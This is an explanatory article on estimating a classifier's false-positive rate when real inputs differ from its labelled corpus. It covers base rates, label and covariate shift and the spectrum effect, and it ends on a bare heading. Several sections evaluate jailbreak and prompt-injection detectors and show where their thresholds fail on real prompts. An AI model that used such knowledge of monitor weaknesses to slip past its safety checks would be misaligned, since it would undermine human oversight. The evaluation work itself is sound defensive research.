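# Estimating a classifier's false-positive rate on real-world data that differ from its labelled training corpus

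## Classifiers, thresholds and the rates that describe their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A binary classifier has two classes, positive and negative. Positive inputs are the ones the classifier is meant to detect, such as spam emails, break-ins on a computer network, requests to a chatbot for help with a crime, or essays written by a language model. A classifier flags an input when it labels it positive. A false positive is a flagged input that is actually negative, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative inputs that the classifier flags.

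False positives affect people who did nothing wrong, such as a student accused of cheating or a chatbot user whose ordinary question is refused. Anyone deploying a classifier will want to know its FPR beforehand, and the usual way to estimate it is to run the classifier on examples whose true class is already known. This gives the FPR on those examples, but the inputs the classifier receives in use may be quite different, and so may its FPR.

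### From score to flag

Most classifiers produce a score that is higher the more an input looks like a positive. The classifier flags an input as positive if its score is above a chosen threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in its introductory machine learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. The filter flags both emails with the threshold at 0.5, but only the first at 0.95.

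Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so false positives and true positives fall together, and the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Google warns against using the midpoint of a 0-to-1 scale when positives are very rare, as when 0.01% of emails are spam. Some scores also don't behave like probabilities. GradSafe, for example, detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model do what its training taught it to refuse. Its score measures how similar the internal signal a prompt produces in the model is to the signal typical of unsafe prompts, so a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary prompts score.

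The classifier gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x when s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold. The FPR is the share of negative inputs that it flags, so it depends on the scoring rule, the threshold, and which negative inputs are counted. People who quote an FPR usually name the classifier and often name the threshold, but they seldom say much about the negative inputs.

### Four outcomes and five rates

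Each input is truly positive or truly negative, and the classifier either flags it or does not, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) | TP + FP |
| Not flagged | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) | FN + TN |
| Total | TP + FN | FP + TN | N, all inputs |

Five rates come out of this table, and most of the confusion about them is confusion about what stands under the fraction line.

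| Rate | Formula | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | all truly negative inputs |
| True-positive rate (TPR), also recall or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | all truly positive inputs |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | all flagged inputs |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / N | all inputs |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / N | all inputs |

The FPR is calculated only from negatives and the TPR only from positives, so doubling the number of positives without changing their makeup changes neither rate. Precision depends on both classes, so it changes with prevalence even if the FPR and TPR stay the same. The flag rate is the only one of these measures that an operator can calculate without knowing the true class of any input.

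The same set of mistakes can give very different error rates, depending on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, and fewer than one item in 1,000 was removed by mistake. About one in ten of the removals was a mistake. Meta gets the smaller figure by dividing the mistaken removals by all content, and the larger one, which is one minus precision, by dividing them by all removals. The FPR divides them by the content that broke no rule. If nearly all content breaks no rule, the FPR must be close to the smaller figure, and a reader who took "one in ten" for the FPR would overestimate it by a factor of about a hundred.

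Precision on the two platforms averaged around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Reviewers measure precision by labelling a sample of the content Meta has acted on, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. Because the sample excludes content Meta left alone, it cannot by itself give a TPR. It gives an FPR only when combined with a count of removals and an estimate of how much content did not break the rules.

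Assigning inputs to the table's columns also requires that every input have a true class that somebody can determine. In practice, a reviewer applies a written policy, and the result depends on the reviewer. Measured prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

A classifier's FPR also depends on what counts as one input. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, but 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. False positives accumulate in the same way. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates detectors for prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Its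 measurements on harmless data include the share of tasks in which a detector flagged at least one document or tool result. If an agent reads 20 harmless items during a task, and a detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, the detector's FPR is 1% per item but about 18% per task.

### The flag-rate identity

Every flag is either a true positive or a false positive, and this ties the rates together. Out of N inputs, prevalence × N are truly positive, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to the TPR. The remaining (1 − prevalence) × N are truly negative, and it flags a share of those equal to the FPR. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives

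flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

The first term on the right is the part of the flag rate that consists of true positives, so precision is that term divided by the whole:

precision = (prevalence × TPR) / (flag rate)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the share of positives that are flagged into the share of flagged items that are positive.

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are positive. That is a prevalence of 0.01%, the share that OpenAI estimated for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, which would look respectable in most published comparisons. It flags 90 of the 100 positives and 1% of the 999,900 negatives, or 9,999 messages. The flag rate is a little over 1%, and precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. A reviewer reading the flagged messages would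 find about 111 false positives for every real case.

If the FPR falls to 0.05% and nothing else changes, the classifier still catches 90 positives, but false flags drop to about 500 and precision rises to 15%. Flag rates this low do occur in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the AI company Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. This is a flag rate rather than an FPR because it counts both correct and mistaken refusals.

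Raising the TPR improves precision far less. A classifier that caught all 100 positives at an FPR of 1% would add ten true flags to about 10,000 and raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. His example is a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so that prevalence is 2 in 100,000. With a perfect TPR and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. With a TPR of 70%, 58% are still real. But if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with a perfect TPR, and Axelsson thinks nobody will care when the alarm goes off. He states that the traffic figures are assumptions, but the FPR limits how useful a detector can be whenever positives are rare.

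The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. The chance that a positive result is correct is then about 1%, though most people who were told only the test's accuracy would think it nearly certain.

By the same arithmetic, an operator who expects an FPR of 0.05% and gets 1% has planned for 500 false flags per million messages but must deal with 10,000. Both rates look close to zero on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

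### AUROC, a summary without a threshold

Research papers often summarize a classifier's performance with the AUROC (or AUC), a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive above every negative gives 1.0.

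The AUROC is useful for comparing scoring rules, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine the FPR at any given threshold. Adding 0.4 to every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but could raise the FPR at a fixed threshold of 0.5 from almost 0 to almost 1. Even a spam filter with an AUROC of 1.0 can sort emails badly if its owner picks a poor threshold, as Google's *ROC and AUC* points out.

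AUROC also gives equal weight to all parts of the FPR axis, but a filter on mostly harmless traffic has to work at an FPR below 1%, which is only a hundredth of the axis. A classifier that caught no positives at FPRs below 1% and every positive at 1% or above would have an AUROC of 0.99.

Real detectors come close to this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity. On one family of attacks against the model Llama 2, a detector named MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. With the threshold set for an FPR of 5%, it caught 11.4% of those attacks, and with the threshold set for 1% it caught none. The attacks missed at the 5% setting scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly raised detection from 11.4% to 100%, while the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The paper recommends reporting the TPR for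 each family of attacks at a stated low FPR, with the AUROC as a complement.

The AUROC, like the FPR, depends on the choice of negatives. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one adaptation of GradSafe to whole conversations had an AUROC of 0.98 at separating attacks from synthetic harmless chats, but 0.76 at separating the same attacks from real users' chats.

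### Labels from one population, inputs from another

Any quoted FPR involves two bodies of data. The labelled corpus is the curated data, with known labels, that developers used to train or test the classifier. The target population is the unfiltered stream of inputs that the classifier receives in use.

The corpus is labelled by design, but labels are scarce in the target population, and low prevalence makes positive examples especially laborious to find. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random messages can expect to find one positive message. On the same 10,000 messages, a classifier with an FPR of 0.05% would produce about five false positives, too few to estimate the rate to within a factor of two.

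So developers gather examples where they can, and how they gather them affects the FPR they measure. The synthetic chats of Sheta and colleagues were 183 conversations generated by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. They were mostly two turns long and uniformly polished, with none of the emotional or adversarial-looking material that real users send. A classifier can easily reach a low FPR on such a corpus. Other collections are deliberately difficult. OpenAI picks test conversations that its models are likely to handle badly, and cautions that the resulting "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Those rates describe errors in a chatbot's replies rather than a classifier's flags, but a classifier's test set can also be weighted towards difficult cases, and its measured FPR will then be higher than it would be on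 real traffic.

Choosing the threshold raises the same difficulty. A developer who wants an FPR of 5% takes a set of known negatives and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. This target of 5% is the nominal FPR. The realised FPR is the rate that the threshold gives on a stated population, and it is guaranteed to match the nominal FPR only on the data used to set the threshold. Many benchmark results use a threshold set this way. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports the TPR at an FPR of 1%, with the threshold chosen on the same negatives used for evaluation. It acknowledges that choosing the threshold this way favours the detectors, since a deployment "would have to pick it in advance".

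The nominal rate is only a forecast of the rate on new inputs, and it can be a poor one. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on real prompts with thresholds set for a 5% FPR on curated instructions, and the realised rates were 12% to 27%. An operator usually has the classifier, a threshold, a labelled corpus and a large volume of real inputs with few or no labels. The problem is to estimate the FPR on those real inputs when most of the labels come from other data.

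## When a change of population changes the false-positive rate

A labelled corpus and a target population can differ in many ways, and only some of them affect the FPR. Writing the rate as a conditional probability makes it easier to see which. Let X be an input drawn at random from some population, and let Y be its true class, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Then

FPR = P(s(X) > τ | Y = 0)

which is the probability that the score exceeds the threshold, given that the input is negative. The condition removes every positive input before any counting begins. An FPR is therefore a property of a classifier and a population together, and for a fixed classifier it can change only if the negatives change.

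*ROC Confidence Bands*, a study of the uncertainty in ROC curves, also simplifies a model to two distributions of scores, one for each class. If attackers invent a jailbreak that a filter misses, the filter's TPR falls, but its FPR doesn't change as long as harmless users keep writing the same kinds of messages.

### Label shift

Under label shift, the target population's class prevalence q(y) differs from the corpus's p(y), but the inputs within each class have the same distribution, so q(x | y) = p(x | y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that a fixed classifier's FPR and TPR are then exactly the same in both populations. This is because the true class affects the classifier's output only through the input, so if the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both populations, the outputs do too.

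Their motivating case is a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients in the months after its release, and 5% in January. As an example of label shift, suppose a similar model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 0.1% to 5%. The flag rate rises from 1.1% to about 5.5%, and precision from 8% to 83%. A hospital that tracked only precision would think the model had improved greatly, although its FPR is still 1%.

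Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman (2017) show in *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases* that multiplying the number of negatives by α leaves the FPR unchanged, because false positives and true negatives both grow by α and the factor cancels. This requires false positives to grow in proportion to negatives, which they will if the additional negatives resemble the old ones.

### Covariate shift

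Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates) changes, but the probability of each class given the input stays the same. That is, q(x) differs from p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). A message that had an even chance of being positive in the corpus still has an even chance in use. But the FPR can change, because it is a rate among negatives, and covariate shift usually changes the mix of inputs among the negatives.

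Suppose a crude filter flags a message if and only if it mentions explosives. Half of the messages that mention explosives are positive, and all the rest are negative. Mentions of explosives are ten times as common in the corpus as in the target population.

| | Labelled corpus | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Messages mentioning explosives, all flagged | 1,000 | 100 |
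| True positives | 500 | 50 |
| False positives | 500 | 50 |
| All negatives | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| FPR | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

The chance that a message is positive, given what it mentions, is the same in both columns, so the only shift is covariate shift. The FPR falls to about a tenth of its old value while precision stays at 50%, the reverse of what happened in the pneumonia case. Precision is the average probability of being positive among flagged inputs, and it stays the same here because the filter flags only one kind of message. Precision could also change if the filter flagged several kinds.

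Label shift and covariate shift are nearly incompatible when prevalence changes. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough is more likely to indicate pneumonia during an epidemic. The probability of the class given the input rises, even though the disease produces the same symptoms. Both kinds of shift can hold only if each input determines its class. A written policy that reviewers apply to the text of a message comes close to meeting this condition. If the text alone determines whether a message breaks the policy, then q(y | x) = p(y | x) for any two populations, provided the policy stays the same. An operator can then assume covariate shift quite safely, but this does not guarantee that the FPR will stay the same.

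An analyst cannot tell from unlabelled data which kind of shift has occurred. Without labels, the target population in the table is 10,000 messages, 100 of them about explosives. If all 100 were positive, the FPR would be zero, and if none were, it would be 1%. Tasche (2023) describes the general problem as ill-posed, because many combinations of inputs and labels match the observed inputs perfectly. The analyst has to narrow the possibilities by making an assumption, and commonly chooses between label shift and covariate shift by reasoning about causes.

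Real populations may fit neither assumption. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years after the company builds its model, departures have risen in some states and fallen in others. Both the prevalence of leaving and its relation to location have changed. They show that unlabelled data can still identify such a shift if it involves only a few features, everything else keeps its distribution given those features and the label, and the unshifted features distinguish the possibilities well enough. Without some such restriction, they note, an estimate of performance on the new data can be arbitrarily bad.

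### A different mix of negatives

Negatives are seldom all of one kind. If they fall into groups, the overall FPR is a weighted average of the rates in the groups,

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

where each weight w is a group's share of all negatives. The overall rate can change because the weights change, even if every group's own rate stays the same.

Suppose a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays by native English speakers and 10% of those by non-native speakers. If non-native speakers wrote 5% of the human-written essays in the training corpus, the FPR there is 1.45%. At a university where they write 40% of them, it is 4.6%, even though the rate within each group is the same. The share of AI-written essays may also be unchanged, so a stable share is not evidence that the original FPR still applies.

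If a developer publishes the false-positive rate for each group, the university can calculate its own overall rate by weighting those rates by its mix of students. This is the simplest case of correcting an estimate by weights. Whatever the mix, the overall rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates, as long as the corpus covers every group and the rate within each group stays the same. If the corpus left out a group, weighting can't supply that group's rate.

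### A different definition of a positive

A classifier's FPR can change while its inputs and flags stay the same, if people change their minds about what counts as positive. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of a million messages, and reviewers find that 800 of the flags are right and 200 wrong, an FPR of 0.02%. The company then decides to allow one category of request that accounts for 500 of the correct flags. Those 500 become false positives, which brings the total to 700 and the FPR to 0.07%. Schools face the same problem when they start to permit language models for correcting grammar, because essays that a detector used to flag correctly become false positives.

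Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call a change in the relation between inputs and classes "concept shift", and consider it the hardest of the common kinds of shift to deal with. They also found that published definitions of covariate shift disagree. Several require the probability of the class given the input to stay fixed, one requires it to change, and others mention only a change in the distribution of inputs. A claim that a method "handles covariate shift" is therefore informative only if the reader knows which definition the paper uses.

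The definition can also change by accident. Different reviewers may label the corpus and the live traffic, or the same reviewers may have received new training in between, as when Meta's measured prevalence of bullying rose. The difference between the FPR on old labels and the FPR on new labels then reflects both a change in the traffic and a change in the standard. Having the current reviewers relabel part of the old corpus would separate the two.

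### The 2005 exchange over ROC curves

Researchers disagreed in the journal *Machine Learning* about how often the FPR stays the same when prevalence changes. The ROC curve was valued partly because it was supposed to stay the same when class proportions changed. If it does, a developer can measure the curve on a test set that is half positive and rely on it where positives are rare. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, advised against relying on this assumption. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, defended the curve in the same issue.

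Both sides agree that an ROC curve, because it plots TPR against FPR, will not change if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Webb and Ting object that a change in prevalence often comes with a change in those distributions, and they give two circumstances in which it would.

In one case, the features cause the class. Their example is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the diary is free. The golfer cannot start playing more often unless the weather, the diary or the rule changes, and a change in the weather or the diary also alters what the days without golf are like. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of all days are pleasant and half are free, independently, so the golfer plays on 25% of days. A classifier that looks only at the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. Its false positives are the pleasant but busy days, which are 25%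 of all days. Days without golf are 75% of all days, so its FPR is 33%.

Suppose golf is now played on 40% of days instead of 25%. If this is because the weather has improved, with 80% of days pleasant and half still free, the FPR doubles to 67%. If it is because more days are free, with 80% free and half still pleasant, the FPR falls to 17%. Prevalence rises by the same amount in both cases, so an analyst who knew only the new prevalence could not tell whether the FPR had risen or fallen.

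Fawcett and Flach grant that the rates are unlikely to stay the same in a domain like this. But they reject the inference that ROC analysis is suspect in general, because in other domains the class causes the features. In an epidemic more people are infected, but the infection produces the same symptoms in the same proportions unless the organism mutates. On a production line for fluorescent tubes, ageing heating elements spoil more of the coatings, but a spoiled coating looks the same as before. In both cases each class looks the same and only the class proportions change. This is label shift, and it leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

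Webb and Ting's other circumstance is a class made up of subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. The FPR can then change whichever way causation runs between the class and the features, as Fawcett and Flach concede with an example of their own. A detector of mobile phone fraud has to tell fraudsters from legitimate customers, who include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies. These groups use their phones differently, so if one grows faster than the others, the distribution of legitimate phone use changes, and the FPR may change too.

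After these concessions, the disagreement is mostly about how often the problem arises. Fawcett and Flach say it is impossible to state which kind of domain is more common. They ask how often the assumption fails in practice, how much harm this causes, and what researchers should use instead, since they consider accuracy and precision-recall graphs worse.

Webb and Ting's caution seems the better default for the FPR of a filter on real traffic. Positives may have a common cause, but the negatives are everything else. An infection causing its symptoms explains why infected people cough, but how many uninfected people cough depends on how many of them have colds, asthma or hay fever at the time.

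The causal argument also assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common the cause is, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) states this assumption explicitly, and also assumes that no hidden third factor influences both cause and effect. If only the frequency of the cause changes, the result is label shift when a classifier predicts the cause from its effect, as in recognising the digit somebody meant to write from the marks on the page, and covariate shift when it predicts the effect from its cause. Independence is plausible for a stable natural mechanism, but it seems less secure for human behaviour, where whatever brings new users to a service may also change what existing users ask.

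Even the direction of causation can be hard to determine. Fawcett and Flach treat phone fraud as a case where the class causes the behaviour. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who build on their distinction, treat credit card fraud as the opposite, arguing that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. For filters that detect misuse of language models, the direction depends on how a positive is defined. If a positive is a message from someone planning harm, the plan causes the text, but if it is a message that breaks a written policy, the text determines the class. The direction is clearer for detectors of AI-written text, because the author comes before the text, but the FPR still depends on which people are writing. An operator will usually learn more by checking whether the negatives have changed than by trying to settle the direction of causation.

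### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors have long known that a test can perform worse in practice than in the study that introduced it. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a study will overrate a test unless it includes a broad enough spectrum of people both with and without the disease. They thought that including such a spectrum, and keeping the diagnosis independent of the test result, might have prevented the early optimism and later disillusion over the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium dye tests.

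Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the FPR. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, show how the FPR can change with the population, using a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and sore throats. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. Another study tests the general population, where 10% have a bacterial infection, and finds a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 8%. A family doctor who adjusted the first study's rates only for the 10% prevalence would conclude that 78% of positive results are correct, whereas the correct figure, using the second study's rates, is 50%.

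People with sore knees are easy negatives for a test of throat infection. Negatives are harder to classify when they have a condition close to the one being tested for. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, can also be raised in people with kidney failure or high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A study that left out such patients would miss the false positives they produce.

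Measurement error has a similar effect where a disease is defined by a cut-off. If diabetes means a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more, a small error can misclassify someone whose true level is 6.9 but not someone at 4.5, so the FPR depends on how many healthy people sit just below the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had a disease of this type. The FPR was 5% when the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, and 1% when people fell into two well-separated groups, as they might in a study that took patients from a hospital and controls from the community.

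Besides these simulations, there is evidence from real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy, which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and a test's TPR or FPR in about a third of them. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence. At that rate, a clinic where prevalence is ten points higher than in the study population would have an FPR one to five points higher. Clinics with more disease tend to see more people who nearly have it, which may partly explain the increase. These results are a reason not to assume label shift in medicine without checking, even though medicine is the standard example of a field where the class causes the features.

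The estimate can also be too high. A test developed on hospital patients with suspected disease will typically have a lower FPR when used to screen the general public, because most people's results are far from the cut-off.

### How benchmarks err in both directions

Corpora often contain easy negatives because of how their builders collect the two classes. Researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to choose people whose status is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice, according to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter of course material. The builder of a text corpus can do the same by taking positives from a collection of attacks and negatives from a collection of recipes. Cleaning the labels may make the problem worse, because a builder who discards every item on which reviewers disagree probably also discards many of the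 negatives that a classifier is most likely to flag wrongly.

A surplus of hard negatives, such as harmless questions about poisons or malware, makes the estimated false-positive rate too high, because these questions make up a far larger share of the labelled set than of real-world messages. Developers have good reason to include them, since they show where a filter goes wrong and make it possible to compare versions without labelling millions of easy messages.

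The following table shows one imaginary filter applied to two benchmarks and to real traffic. The last three columns show each group's percentage of the negatives.

| Kind of negative | Filter's FPR | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0.01% | 98% | 20% | 90% |
| News and fiction about violence | 1% | 2% | 40% | 9% |
| Professional questions on dangerous subjects | 20% | 0% | 40% | 1% |
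| Overall FPR | | 0.03% | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The easy benchmark understates the real rate by a factor of ten, and the hard one overstates it by a factor of 28. In real traffic, two thirds of the false positives come from the professional questions, although these are only 1% of the negatives. If they replaced enough everyday requests to make up 2%, the overall FPR would rise from 0.3% to 0.5%. A group too small to stand out in a random sample can therefore make an estimate badly wrong.

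A benchmark with the wrong mix can also lead people to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose a second filter has an FPR of 0.5% on everyday requests, 0.5% on news and fiction, and 5% on professional questions. On the hard benchmark, its FPR is 2.3% and the first filter's is 8.4%, so the second filter looks much better. But on real traffic its FPR is about 0.55%, nearly twice the first filter's.

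## How far benchmark rates have missed the rates on real inputs

The filter in the last table was hypothetical, but in 2026 several researchers measured the same kind of error in working classifiers by running each on two or more sets of harmless inputs. A classifier's FPR on one set was often several times its FPR on another, and one classifier had rates of 1.12% and 82.14%.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

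Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly, a collection of harmless, curated questions and instructions, such as a question about how hardwood differs from softwood. They then measured the FPR on two other collections of harmless prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat, which real people had typed into chatbots.

The study tested five detectors on each of four small open language models, giving 20 detector-model pairs. MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe (a weighted sum of internal signals) use the language model's internal activity. Windowed perplexity uses only the text and gives high scores to passages with improbable wording.

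For each pair, they used 200 Dolly prompts to set the threshold for a nominal FPR of 5%. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. The actual FPRs on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat were as follows.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
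| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

All but one of the 20 rates are above the nominal 5%, and MTK's are 2.3 to 5.4 times that level. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs also had rates above 5%, although the rate for HiddenDetect on Llama 3 was only 0.2 percentage points higher.

Some pairs would exceed 5% by chance, because a threshold set at the top 5% of 200 prompts depends on only ten of them. Another 200 prompts from Dolly might have given a different threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if harmless prompts had the same score distribution in both collections, the realised rate would exceed about 9% only one time in 20. Sixteen of the rates in the table are above 9%, and most of the excesses remained significant after a correction for testing many pairs.

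The researchers had about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts for setting thresholds, so they also checked whether having fewer Dolly prompts explained the Dolly threshold's higher FPR. When they set MTK's threshold on the same number of ToxicChat prompts as Dolly prompts, its FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

Dolly prompts differ from real users' prompts in subject and style. In addition, MTK and the linear probe both rely on a bank of 800 harmless prompts, 300 of which came from Dolly. The researchers did not use these 300 to set the thresholds, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled them and so received low scores. This resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity exceeded 5% on all four models without it.

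### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

Fomin (2026) measured the effect of familiarity more directly in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using a linear probe trained to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1's internal activity. Most of the datasets in the training pool contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could do well by learning which dataset a prompt came from. The datasets were easy to tell apart, since a classifier trained to identify them was right for 89% of prompts.

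Fomin therefore retrained the probe once for each dataset, leaving that dataset out of training and then testing on it. FPRs differed greatly across the five harmless datasets at the same threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out of training | Content | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Questions and instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | Questions and instructions | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 4.9% |
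| 10k Prompts | Assorted prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron | Company emails | 17.4% |

The probe's FPR on Enron emails was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. The two figures come from different samples, but each had thousands of emails, so chance cannot explain a twentyfold difference. A company running this probe on its staff's email would do better to expect something like 17.4%, because the developer has never seen its email either.

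The FPR across all five datasets was 6.8%. That average depends on how many prompts Fomin took from each dataset, about 10,000 from most of them, and no real service receives that mixture. Other classifiers' FPRs varied at least as much from dataset to dataset. When Fomin instructed a language model to judge prompts as a security analyst would, it flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs overall but 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

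Dolly had the lowest FPR of the five, which fits the results of Tehabsim and colleagues. If Dolly prompts are unusually easy to recognise as harmless, a threshold that 5% of them exceed will be too low for most other traffic.

### The cost in detection

Raising the threshold to bring the FPR back down also reduces detections. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this loss by resetting every threshold using about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts. The table gives their results for Llama 2. Detection is the average TPR over twelve kinds of attack, weighted equally regardless of how common each is in practice.

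| Detector on Llama 2 | FPR, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

When tested on Dolly, MTK detects 96.5% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. On ToxicChat, it detects 96.5% only at an FPR of 23.6%, and at an FPR of about 5% it detects 57.0%. An FPR estimate that is too low therefore also overstates the detection rate, because the operator will not be able to keep the threshold that produced it.

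The error can also change which detector looks best. MTK has the highest detection rate with thresholds set on Dolly, but the linear probe and GradSafe both beat it by more than ten percentage points when all three must meet the same false-positive limit on ToxicChat.

The losses on the other models were often larger. The linear probe's detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, and GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. Detection rose only for HiddenDetect on Mistral, from 3.7% to 9.4%, because the threshold set on Dolly had been stricter than necessary on ToxicChat and was lowered. When the allowed false-positive rate was 1% instead of 5%, none of the four detectors that read internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

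### How real the real prompts are

ToxicChat and WildChat are closer to everyday use than Dolly, but neither is an unfiltered sample of what a chatbot receives. A public dataset contains only conversations that somebody was free to publish, which probably excludes most business use and anything confidential. Tehabsim and colleagues also removed duplicates, so if a classifier wrongly flags a prompt that thousands of people copy from the same website, their test counts one mistake where an operator would see thousands.

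Both collections contain some harmful prompts, so the researchers had to use labels to select the negatives. If WildChat's automatic labelling misses an attack and a detector flags that attack, the test counts a false positive, and the measured FPR is too high.

Attacks that the labels missed could hardly account for the whole gap. MTK on Llama 2 flagged 100 of the 500 WildChat prompts (20%). For its true FPR to be 5%, about 79 of those 100 would have to be missed attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that the results barely changed when they removed prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak attempt. Labelling errors can also make the measured FPR too low, if the automatic process throws out hard negatives.

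False-positive rates can also differ between two sets of real users' prompts. With thresholds set on Dolly, the linear probe on Mistral flagged 16.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts and 25.6% of the harmless WildChat prompts, while GradSafe on Llama 3 flagged 11.0% and 18.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still imperfectly.

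Another service's real prompts are therefore a better basis for an estimate than curated ones, but the estimate may still be far from the true rate. A company such as Anthropic can avoid this problem by measuring its filters on its own production traffic. Researchers studying detectors of AI-written text can avoid the labelling problem by using web pages from before language models were common.

### Four kinds of harmless input

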